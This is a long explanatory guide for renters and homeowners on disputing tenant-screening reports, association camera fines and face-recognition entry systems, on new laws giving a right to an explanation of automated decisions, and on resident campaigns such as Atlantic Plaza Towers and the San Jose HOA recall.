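In April 2024 HUD issued guidance recommending that landlords let applicants dispute the accuracy or relevance of negative information. GAO reported that by February 2025 the guidance was no longer on HUD's public website. HUD officials said they were reviewing it under an executive order, but HUD also told GAO that it was updating the site and that the guidance remained in effect.

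### A correction that comes too late

Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant and holds the apartment for three more days, but the file takes nine days to arrive. These periods are illustrative, except for the legal time limits.

| Day | The applicant | The apartment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the denial | Held for three days |
| 1 | Requests the file | Held |
| 3 | Waits | Another tenant signs a lease |
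| 10 | Receives the file and sends a dispute | Occupied soon afterward |
| 40 | The 30 days for reinvestigation end | Occupied |
| 47 | The written result is due, five business days later | Occupied |

Even if the applicant disputed the report the same day the landlord handed it over, the screening company could take 30 days to respond. The landlord does not have to hold the apartment in the meantime or reconsider the decision when the correction arrives. The corrected report may help with the next application, but only if the next landlord uses the same company or the error has not spread to other companies.

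The applicant should contact the landlord and the screening company on the same day. The landlord can read a court docket in a few minutes and approve the application without waiting for the company's reinvestigation. A specific request, such as to hold the apartment until 5 p.m. the next day, is easier to grant than an open-ended one.

Renters are better off finding an error before they apply. One screening company told GAO that it lets renters review their information and add comments for the landlord in advance. Nationwide tenant screening companies must also give renters a free copy of their file once a year on request. An empty file does not guarantee a clean report, because a company may not search court records until a landlord orders one.

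Nobody appears to publish how often tenant screening disputes succeed. The complaint figures that GAO cites don't include outcomes. Three companies told GAO that they review and correct inaccurate information when a renter or owner reports it, as the law requires. The closest figure comes from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study of ordinary credit reports, in which about four in five people who filed disputes got some change to their reports. Tenants disputing court records might do worse, because the study's participants had help finding errors and a credit bureau can ask a lender about a debt.

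### An owner fined by an association

State law and the governing documents set the procedure for a fine. Florida and California differ in who decides and in what happens afterward.

| | Florida homeowners' association | California association |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the hearing | At least 14 days | At least 10 days |
| Who hears the owner | A committee independent of the board | The board |
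| Written result | Within 7 days | Within about two weeks |
| Time to produce records | 10 business days | 10 business days for the current year, 30 days for the two years before |
| Penalty for withholding records | $50 a day for up to 10 days | Up to $500 per request |
| Free meeting to resolve the dispute | Not required | On the owner's request |

Owners should first check the notice. In Florida it must describe the violation, how to correct it and the right to a hearing, according to Hyman, so an owner can challenge a letter that only demands money.

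On the same day, the owner should ask the association in writing to preserve the images. If the association deletes images after 30 days and the notice arrives on day 20, the owner has ten days left. The association will usually have saved the picture of the flagged car, but perhaps not the next frame, which shows a second car in the other lane. In Florida, a records request is worth sending by certified mail, because if the association then misses the deadline, a court presumes it did so willfully.

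The request should cover the original images with timestamps, the camera's last accuracy check, the rule, the fine schedule and the list of dismissed flags. Few statutes expressly entitle an owner to see camera evidence before a hearing, and a board may refuse to release images of other people. The owner can offer to accept copies with other people's faces and plates blurred. If the board still refuses, the owner should ask the committee to record the refusal.

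Attending the hearing is free, and owners lose many of their best arguments if they skip it or pay the fine first. They should start with mistakes that are easy to prove, such as a misidentified car, late notice, a board director sitting on a Florida fining committee, or a fine above the legal cap. Courts often defer to a board's judgment about what a community needs, but a board that skips a required step has a much weaker claim to that deference.

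In California, an owner who still disagrees can request internal dispute resolution, a free meeting with a director. The association must take part but doesn't have to change its decision. Any agreement should be in writing and signed. If they don't reach one, the owner can pay the fine under protest and sue for a refund in small claims court, where filing usually costs under $100 and neither side can normally bring a lawyer.

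### A tenant facing a new entry system

A tenant who receives a notice about face recognition or app-based entry should check, before enrolling, whether the lease promises keys or allows new building rules. If the lease lets the tenant refuse, that protection ends when the lease expires, regardless of when the system was installed.

Rent regulation can extend that protection past renewal. In New York, an owner of rent-stabilized housing generally needs the state housing agency's approval to change a required service, and tenants can object or complain for free. Tenants usually have difficulty showing that a new lock changes a service rather than just how it is provided.

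A tenant who needs another way to enter the building because of a disability can ask for an accommodation under the Fair Housing Act at any time, and the landlord can't charge for it. The landlord has no fixed deadline to respond, but a long delay can amount to a refusal. A tenant who simply dislikes the entry system doesn't qualify for an accommodation.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Can my landlord require me to use facial recognition* advises tenants to request other ways to enter in writing and to keep a record of every exchange. The letter should state that the tenant does not consent, cite the relevant lease term or law, request a key by a specific date and ask what the system would store. The tenant should send it before the old key stops working. Otherwise the tenant may have to enroll to get home, and the landlord can later cite the enrollment as consent.

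Withholding rent in protest is risky because it gives the landlord a reason to evict. But nearly every state prohibits landlords from locking out tenants without a court order. A landlord who disables the only key of a tenant who refused to enroll may be breaking that law, and a court can quickly order the landlord to restore access.

### What residents usually cannot see

Even a resident who follows every step will rarely learn how the system works.

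| Item | Why it is hard to get | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its weights | The vendor treats them as trade secrets, and the landlord rarely has them | The records and main factors behind the result |
| The applicant's score | The FCRA lets the screening company leave it out of the file | The landlord's copy of the report |
| The match threshold or cutoff score | Landlords generally have no duty to disclose it | The result, and whether a person can override it |
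| The vendor contract | Private tenants usually have no right to it, though association owners often do | The terms on storage, sharing and deletion |
| The search log | The vendor may hold it, and it contains other people's data | Searches for the resident's own plate or apartment |

Florida's records law exempts software from disclosure, along with information that a gated community collects about guests' visits. A lawsuit can force disclosure, as the CrimSAFE trial did, but a judge may order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential. For most residents, the underlying record is easier to get and more useful than details of how the software works. For example, a tenant who can show that an eviction case was dismissed doesn't need to know how much the case counted toward the score.

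### Arbitration, legal fees and retaliation

An arbitration clause can keep a resident out of court. It may be in the lease or in the terms of a smart lock app or rental application website. Some terms let users opt out in writing within a short period, often 30 days, and many allow claims in small claims court. California courts have refused to enforce arbitration clauses in residential leases, but that doesn't settle whether a vendor's separate terms are enforceable. An arbitration clause doesn't prevent anyone from complaining to a government agency.

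Legal fees are a bigger obstacle for many owners. Suppose an owner sues over a $100 fine in a state where the loser pays both sides' legal fees. Each side would spend $6,000 on lawyers, and the owner has a 70 percent chance of winning. The owner would pay nothing after a win but $12,100 after a loss, so the expected cost is $3,630. The owner would need a better than 99 percent chance of winning for the lawsuit to cost less on average than paying the fine. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a hearing or small claims court is usually the better place to contest one fine. A lawsuit makes more sense if the same rule will produce dozens of fines.

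An applicant who sues a screening company under the FCRA faces much less risk. If the company loses, it pays the applicant's reasonable legal fees. An applicant who loses owes the company's fees only if they filed in bad faith or to harass. For a willful violation, a court can award $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss, plus punitive damages.

Residents may also fear retaliation for complaining. The Fair Housing Act prohibits retaliation for a fair housing complaint, and most states protect tenants who report housing violations. In New York, a court presumes retaliation if a landlord tries to evict a tenant within a year of a protected complaint, though the landlord can prove another reason. Florida prohibits condo associations from fining an owner mainly for complaining in good faith to a government agency. A resident who writes only that a camera is unpleasant might not be protected,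 which is another reason to cite a law or lease term.

### Rights to an explanation or an appeal

Starting January 1, 2027, California and Colorado will require explanations of some automated housing decisions. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2018.

| | California | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which landlords | For-profit businesses above a size threshold | Any doing business in the state | Any size |
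| Which decisions | Those made without real human involvement | Those an automated output materially influences | Solely automated ones with serious effects |
| Explanation | On request | Within 30 days of a denial | On request, normally within a month |
| Human review | An appeal, or a choice to opt out | If "commercially reasonable" | Required when the law allows the automated decision |
| Who enforces | State agencies | The attorney general | Regulators and courts |

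None of these laws is likely to help an owner fined for speeding, because a fine is not a decision about leasing or buying a home. A tenant who objects to an entry system would have the same problem under the two state laws. The European rule might apply to the fine if no person reviewed it and its effects were serious enough.

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its rules in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026 (*CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). The duties for significant automated decisions start a year later (Bloomberg Government, *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, 2025).

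The rules cover a business only if it has roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). If rent averaged $2,500 a month, a landlord would need about 930 apartments to reach the revenue threshold.

The rules also don't apply to a landlord if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Metropolitan told Mary Louis that it could not override her screening result, which suggests the kind of process the rules would cover. However, California's privacy law largely exempts uses of data that the FCRA already regulates, so the rules may not apply to an ordinary tenant screening report.

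**Colorado** replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers residential leases and has no size threshold. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), the new law also covers kinds of data that California exempts.

A Colorado landlord will have to tell applicants in advance that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a denial, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how to find out the tool's name, developer and data sources. Applicants can correct wrong facts but not scores or predictions. They can also ask for a review by a trained person who looks at the evidence, can overrule the decision and doesn't default to the tool's output.

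The act lets a landlord withhold trade secrets, but the landlord has to tell the applicant when it does. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give a landlord 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The act creates no private right to sue, but applicants can still sue under the state's discrimination laws. The act divides fault between the landlord and the developer according to each one's share, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory use of the tool to the other.

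How useful the explanation is depends partly on rules the attorney general must adopt before January 1. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the landlord to give reasons more specific than "internal standards or policies" and to disclose any score that was a principal reason.

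Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a revised October draft still lets people obtain their scores, which could reveal how a proprietary model works. That is a reasonable concern if one person can collect thousands of scores, but a single applicant's score reveals very little. Crenshaw also wants the state to exclude tools that only apply cutoffs chosen by people. This could exempt filters like CrimSAFE from the law, even though the reasons for a filter's decisions are the easiest to explain.

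The attorney general had apparently not issued final rules by early December, and has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date. Even if the law takes effect on time, an explanation that arrives 30 days after a denial will come too late for most applicants to get the apartment.

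In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone an apartment would probably have such an effect. If the decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person gave explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

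In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. The court rejected the argument that a scoring company only calculates a number and the customer makes the decision. A tenant score that a landlord nearly always follows would fit the court's description. This reasoning is almost the reverse of the Second Circuit's in the CoreLogic case, which relieved the screening company of liability because the landlord made the final choice.

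In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it and decide how much to disclose.

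## Organizing with other residents

Getting one resident's fine cancelled or screening report corrected usually leaves the system in place for everyone else. Removing or limiting it requires persuading an owner, a board or a regulator, which is easier for a group. The best-known success is probably the one at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex of 718 apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn.

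### Atlantic Plaza Towers

In July 2018 the owner, Nelson Management Group, asked New York's housing agency, Homes and Community Renewal, for permission to replace the key fobs with a StoneLock face recognition system. Nelson did not tell the tenants, according to *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application to Install Facial Recognition* (2019), a statement from their lawyers at Legal Services NYC. The tenants found out that fall, when the agency wrote to them.

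According to *The landlord wants facial recognition in its rent-stabilized buildings. Why?*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda, some tenants missed the letter about the plan because they weren't getting their mail. The buildings had new mailboxes, and these tenants had refused to pose for the photograph required to get a key. One morning in late October, five tenants went to the lobby to tell their neighbors about the plan. A few days later, they received a notice that included security camera pictures of them and told them not to campaign or linger there. Tenants in New York may meet peacefully almost anywhere in their building if they don't block the way, but management said these tenants had blocked it.

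Hundreds of tenants wrote to the agency to object and ask for more time. Brooklyn Legal Services, which represents tenants for free, learned of the plan from a client facing eviction, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn Landlord Wants To Install Facial Recognition Tech At Rent-Stabilized Complex* (2019). The tenants filed their first objection in January 2019. In February, Nelson sent a security representative to explain the system, but tenants said they got no answers to basic questions about who could see their data.

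On May 1, 2019, the lawyers filed a full opposition on behalf of 134 tenants. They made four main arguments:

- **Security.** The buildings already had a guard, 24-hour cameras and key fobs, and Nelson had not identified a security problem that face recognition would solve.
- **Privacy.** When the agency approved key fobs elsewhere, it prohibited owners from keeping confidential information, such as Social Security numbers, in the fob database. The tenants argued that face data broke the same standard.
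- **Accuracy.** About 90 percent of the tenants were people of color and 80 percent were women, and the software might fail to recognize them.
- **Rent law.** Rent-stabilized tenants can renew on the same terms, and a required face scan would be a new term.

The rent law argument was probably the strongest, because it did not depend on how well StoneLock worked. The accuracy argument was weaker than it sounded. CityLab cited an error rate of 34.7 percent for Black women, but that figure came from a study of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The study did not measure how often entry systems fail to recognize enrolled residents.

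Nelson replied that the purpose was security, that the data would be encrypted and that no outside party would get it. StoneLock told CityLab that it had no access to the data, which the landlord would control. That was unlikely to reassure these tenants, since it was the landlord they distrusted. According to Legal Services NYC, the building manager regularly slipped photographs under tenants' doors to accuse them of breaking rules.

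In November 2019 Robert Nelson, the company's president, turned up unexpectedly at a tenants' meeting and said he was dropping the plan, Gothamist reported. The next day he announced that the company would withdraw its application. *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (The Real Deal, 2019) reported the decision that week. The agency therefore never ruled on the tenants' arguments, and another owner could make the same application.

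### The bills that followed

The Atlantic Plaza dispute helped put face recognition in housing on legislators' agendas. In October 2019 a City Council member proposed requiring landlords to provide physical keys (Mena, 2019, *Fighting facial recognition tech, new bill would mandate keys*), and Atlantic Plaza tenants testified at a hearing on the proposal. The Council passed a milder law, the Tenant Data Privacy Act, on April 29, 2021 (Biometric Update, *Another hyper-focused biometric privacy law*). The dispute over Latch's smart locks, which was in the news at the same time as the Atlantic Plaza dispute, also influenced legislators.

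A majority of sponsors does not guarantee a bill a vote. *NYC Council Introduction 425* (2024), which would have banned face recognition in apartment buildings, had 27 sponsors on the 51-member Council when it lapsed at the end of the session. According to Lane, the current bill on stores and arenas still needed the speaker's backing in August 2026, although most members had signed on.

### Why the campaign worked

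The need for state approval was probably decisive. Because of it, tenants heard about the system before it was installed, could object to the state agency, and had more than a year to organize. They could still have lost, since the agency had previously approved key fobs and cards over tenants' appeals. In an unregulated building, a landlord could have installed the scanners without asking anyone, and tenants might have learned about them from a notice in the elevator.

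Lawyers working for free turned the tenants' complaints into a legal filing. Press coverage brought in outside experts, and the New York Civil Liberties Union and several AI researchers sent supporting letters. Tranae' Moran, one of the organizers, writes in *Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenants Won a Halt to Facial Recognition* (2020) that it helped to have data scientists explain the technology and its errors.

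The tenants also did a great deal of work themselves. More than half of them joined the campaign, according to *Automating Gentrification in Times of Crisis* (McElroy, 2023). The 134 tenants named in the filing came from fewer than one in five apartments, even if no two lived together. That was enough, but the difference suggests that many more people will support a campaign than will put their names on a legal document against their landlord.

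It is impossible to tell from one success which of these advantages mattered most. A large group is not always necessary. Only five tenants sued in the Latch dispute, and they got physical keys, though they also had a lawyer.

### Knickerbocker Village and Taino Towers

Knickerbocker Village, an affordable complex of about 1,600 apartments on Manhattan's Lower East Side, got face recognition in 2013, after Hurricane Sandy damaged the buildings. According to *Landlord Technologies of Gentrification*, by McElroy, Vergerio and Garcia-Salazar, the manager tried the system in one building of 140 apartments, said there had been no complaints, and extended it to the other buildings.

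The owner did not apply for state approval, so the tenants had no pending application to oppose. It is unclear whether the unusual program that governs the complex required approval. Some tenants later complained that the scanners failed on sunny and rainy days, though one tenant leader found the system fairly convenient when it worked. In 2019 the owner said it would look at alternatives. Tenants had asked for the system to be removed but had not succeeded by June 2023, according to McElroy.

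Taino Towers, a low-income complex in East Harlem, installed a system from the same company, FST21, in 2013. Guerrero wrote in August 2026 that the owners of both complexes "backed down" after tenants resisted. That is hard to reconcile with McElroy's account that both systems were installed and running. The owners may have removed them since 2023, but Guerrero gives no date or details.

Timing is the clearest difference between these complexes and Atlantic Plaza. Residents who object before installation keep using their old keys while the dispute continues, but if they object afterward, the scanners stay in use in the meantime and the owner has already paid for them. Homeowners often start late too. In the license plate reader disputes that ABC7 San Francisco and ABC13 Houston reported, residents began objecting publicly after the cameras were up.

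### Research on landlord technology in New York

McElroy, Vergerio and Garcia-Salazar use the term "landlord tech" for what the industry calls property technology. They argue that owners in gentrifying neighborhoods use face recognition to catch tenants in minor lease violations, push them out and attract richer ones. They drew on tenants' testimony at hearings and press conferences, information from legal advocates, news articles and rental listings. In April 2021 they found 498 New York apartments on Craigslist that advertised a "virtual doorman", 77 percent of them in Brooklyn.

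The company Teman marketed its GateGuard intercom as a way to detect illegal sublets, and reportedly pitched it to landlords as a way around rent regulation. This is strong evidence of what the company thought landlords would pay for, but it does not show how many landlords used the intercom to evict anyone.

The method cannot establish how common the practice is. Buildings where tenants protested are more likely to appear in testimony and news stories than buildings where nobody minded. A "virtual doorman" may be only a video intercom, so the listings cannot be used to count face recognition systems. Guerrero reports that landlords have mostly installed face recognition in upscale buildings, which suggests that many use it to attract tenants rather than remove them. To test whether face recognition causes evictions, researchers would need to compare the change in eviction rates after installation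 with the change over the same period in similar buildings that kept their keys.

The researchers were also participants, working with Moran and Fabian Rogers, who founded the OceanHill-Brownsville Alliance after the Atlantic Plaza campaign to help other tenants organize. This gave them access to people and details an outsider might have missed, but they may not have looked as hard for satisfied tenants.

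### Residents who want cameras

At Diego Beekman Mutual Housing, in the Bronx, residents told reporters they welcomed face recognition. Tenants took ownership of the low-income complex in 2003, after severe crime and disrepair. It now has 38 buildings, and its management company spent $2.5 million on key fobs linked to face recognition, according to The City's *Facial recognition finds its match in once crime-plagued Bronx housing complex*. One resident credited the cameras and other community efforts with making the neighborhood safer.

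The City quoted only a few people, and some did not know that the cameras could recognize faces. One woman remembered giving management photographs of herself and her four children to get a fob, but did not remember being told about face recognition. She said she didn't mind. Another resident insisted that the system did not have his face, then said he would gladly provide a picture. These residents supported the system mostly because they wanted less crime, and nobody had asked them to choose between face recognition and ordinary cameras.

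Residents who want cameras can use the same methods as those who oppose them. A petition for garage cameras that includes a count of thefts is more useful to a board than a general demand for security. Supporters may also win over some opponents by asking for limits in the same motion, such as a ban on using footage for minor violations.

### The San Jose recall

Owners in an association can replace the people who run it. At Garden Park Village, a San Jose condominium complex with more than 200 units, security cameras went up around early 2024. Residents said that fines then rose sharply and that many notices included camera screenshots. According to NBC Bay Area's *'This has to stop'*, workers also climbed onto roofs to look for violations on private patios.

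A parking violation cost $175, compared with $70 for a similar city ticket. Liliana Alvarez, who had owned her home since 2009, received ten fines and owed more than $1,800. Other owners said the board had fined them for cars that weren't theirs. Residents could contest fines in short hearings over Zoom but said they rarely won.

Dozens of residents, many of them immigrants who did not speak English, met every week for months. They collected enough owners' signatures to force a recall vote in March 2025. Owners removed all but one of the directors and elected Alvarez and another organizer, according to NBC Bay Area's *Residents oust San Jose HOA board over 'ridiculous' fines, privacy concerns*. Before the vote, the old board had declined to give the station an interview or a written statement, so the coverage does not include its reasons for the crackdown.

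Accounts of the recall often mention drones. NBC Bay Area's two reports describe cameras and rooftop inspectors but no drones. *How to Avoid the Legal Pitfalls of Your Condo/HOA Camera System* (Humphrey, 2025), from a later trade newsletter, does mention them. Fines seem to have mattered more than surveillance. The new directors promised to change the association's rules and business practices and to look into cancelling unpaid fines, but NBC Bay Area reported no plan to remove the cameras. A campaign against cameras that had cost nobody any money might have had more trouble getting enough votes.

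### From records request to recall

An owner can start with a records request, which doesn't require anyone else's support. The request should cover the vendor contract, the minutes approving it, the total fines collected and, where state law allows, the owners' names and mailing addresses. Organizers will need the addresses later because many owners may live elsewhere and know nothing about the dispute.

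The next step is to petition for a special meeting, stating the exact motion that owners want to pass. California lets 5 percent of owners demand a meeting, and Florida generally lets 10 percent do so in a homeowners' association. Organizers should collect more signatures than they need, because the board may reject signatures from tenants or from a second owner of the same home. At the meeting, owners can usually vote only on matters listed in the notice.

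If the board is willing to compromise, a rule change is easier than a recall. Adams Stirling's *Regulating Drones* says a California board can adopt a rule after 28 days' notice, and that an association can restrict or ban drones this way. A board could also adopt a rule against using camera footage to fine people for trash cans, but the next board could repeal it just as easily. An amendment to the recorded declaration would last longer but needs far more votes.

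California owners can also overturn some new rules. Within 30 days of the board's announcement, 5 percent of them can demand a vote. This works for a new parking rule or schedule of fines, but probably not for a decision to buy cameras, because a purchase is not a rule that residents have to follow.

A recall is harder, mainly because many owners don't vote. The table shows the numbers for a hypothetical association of 200 homes with one vote each. It assumes that the California association's documents require half the owners to take part.

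| | California | Florida homeowners' association |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures to call a meeting | 10 | 20 |
| Owners who must take part | 100 | 101, all in favor |
| Votes to remove a director | 51, if 100 owners vote | 101 |

In the California association, a recall with 90 ballots would fail for lack of a quorum even if all 90 favored it. The board's supporters may therefore do better by not voting than by voting no. Suppose 70 owners favor a recall and 35 oppose it. The recall passes if all 105 vote, but fails if the 35 opponents don't return their ballots.

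In a Florida recall, an owner who doesn't respond has the same effect as one who votes no. If absentee landlords who ignore the mail own 40 of an association's 200 homes, organizers need votes from 101 of the other 160 homes, or 63 percent, to reach a majority of all 200. Some California associations let owners give all their votes to one candidate, and in those associations a minority can sometimes save a single director unless the recall covers the whole board.

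Organizers also need people who are willing to serve on the board. A new board inherits the old one's contracts, so it may have to pay for cameras it has switched off. Before the vote, candidates should find out when the association can cancel those contracts and how much canceling would cost.

If the local police can search an association's license plate readers, residents can press the city as well as the association. More than 55 local governments ended contracts with Flock Safety in the year before June 2026, according to Marlow and Stanley. Their ACLU guide is about police contracts, and ending a police contract does not remove an association's own cameras. But an association could apply the guide's priorities to its own contract: how long to keep the data, who receives it and how they may use it.

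### Where organizing is difficult

Rejected applicants rarely meet because they apply on different days, receive separate letters and then look elsewhere. The landlord and the screening company have the list of people who were turned down, and no applicant can get it without a lawsuit. Housing counselors and voucher program staff are more likely to notice a pattern because they see many applicants. With the applicants' permission, they can collect denial letters and compare the landlords, screening companies and reasons given.

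Tenants can't vote in an owner-run association, but they can help organize. At Garden Park Village, renters received fines and went to the weekly meetings, but only owners could vote in the recall. Renters can still share copies of their violation notices, speak to neighbors and ask their own landlords to vote. A landlord who has to pay the fines may be easier to persuade than one who passes them on to the tenant.

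Short leases make a long campaign difficult. Atlantic Plaza tenants organized for about 13 months, longer than a typical one-year lease. They could stay because they had a right to renew, and some had lived there for decades. If 134 tenants sign a petition in a building where 40 percent of residents leave each year, only about 80 of them will still live there a year later. Tenants without a right to renew also have to worry that the landlord will not renew their lease, and proving retaliation takes time even where it is illegal.

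For these tenants, a smaller request made early is more realistic than a long campaign to remove the whole system. Ten tenants could sign one letter asking for an ordinary key before the landlord collects the old ones. Tenants whose leases end in the same month can ask for the key as a condition of renewing, which gives a landlord with empty apartments a reason to agree.
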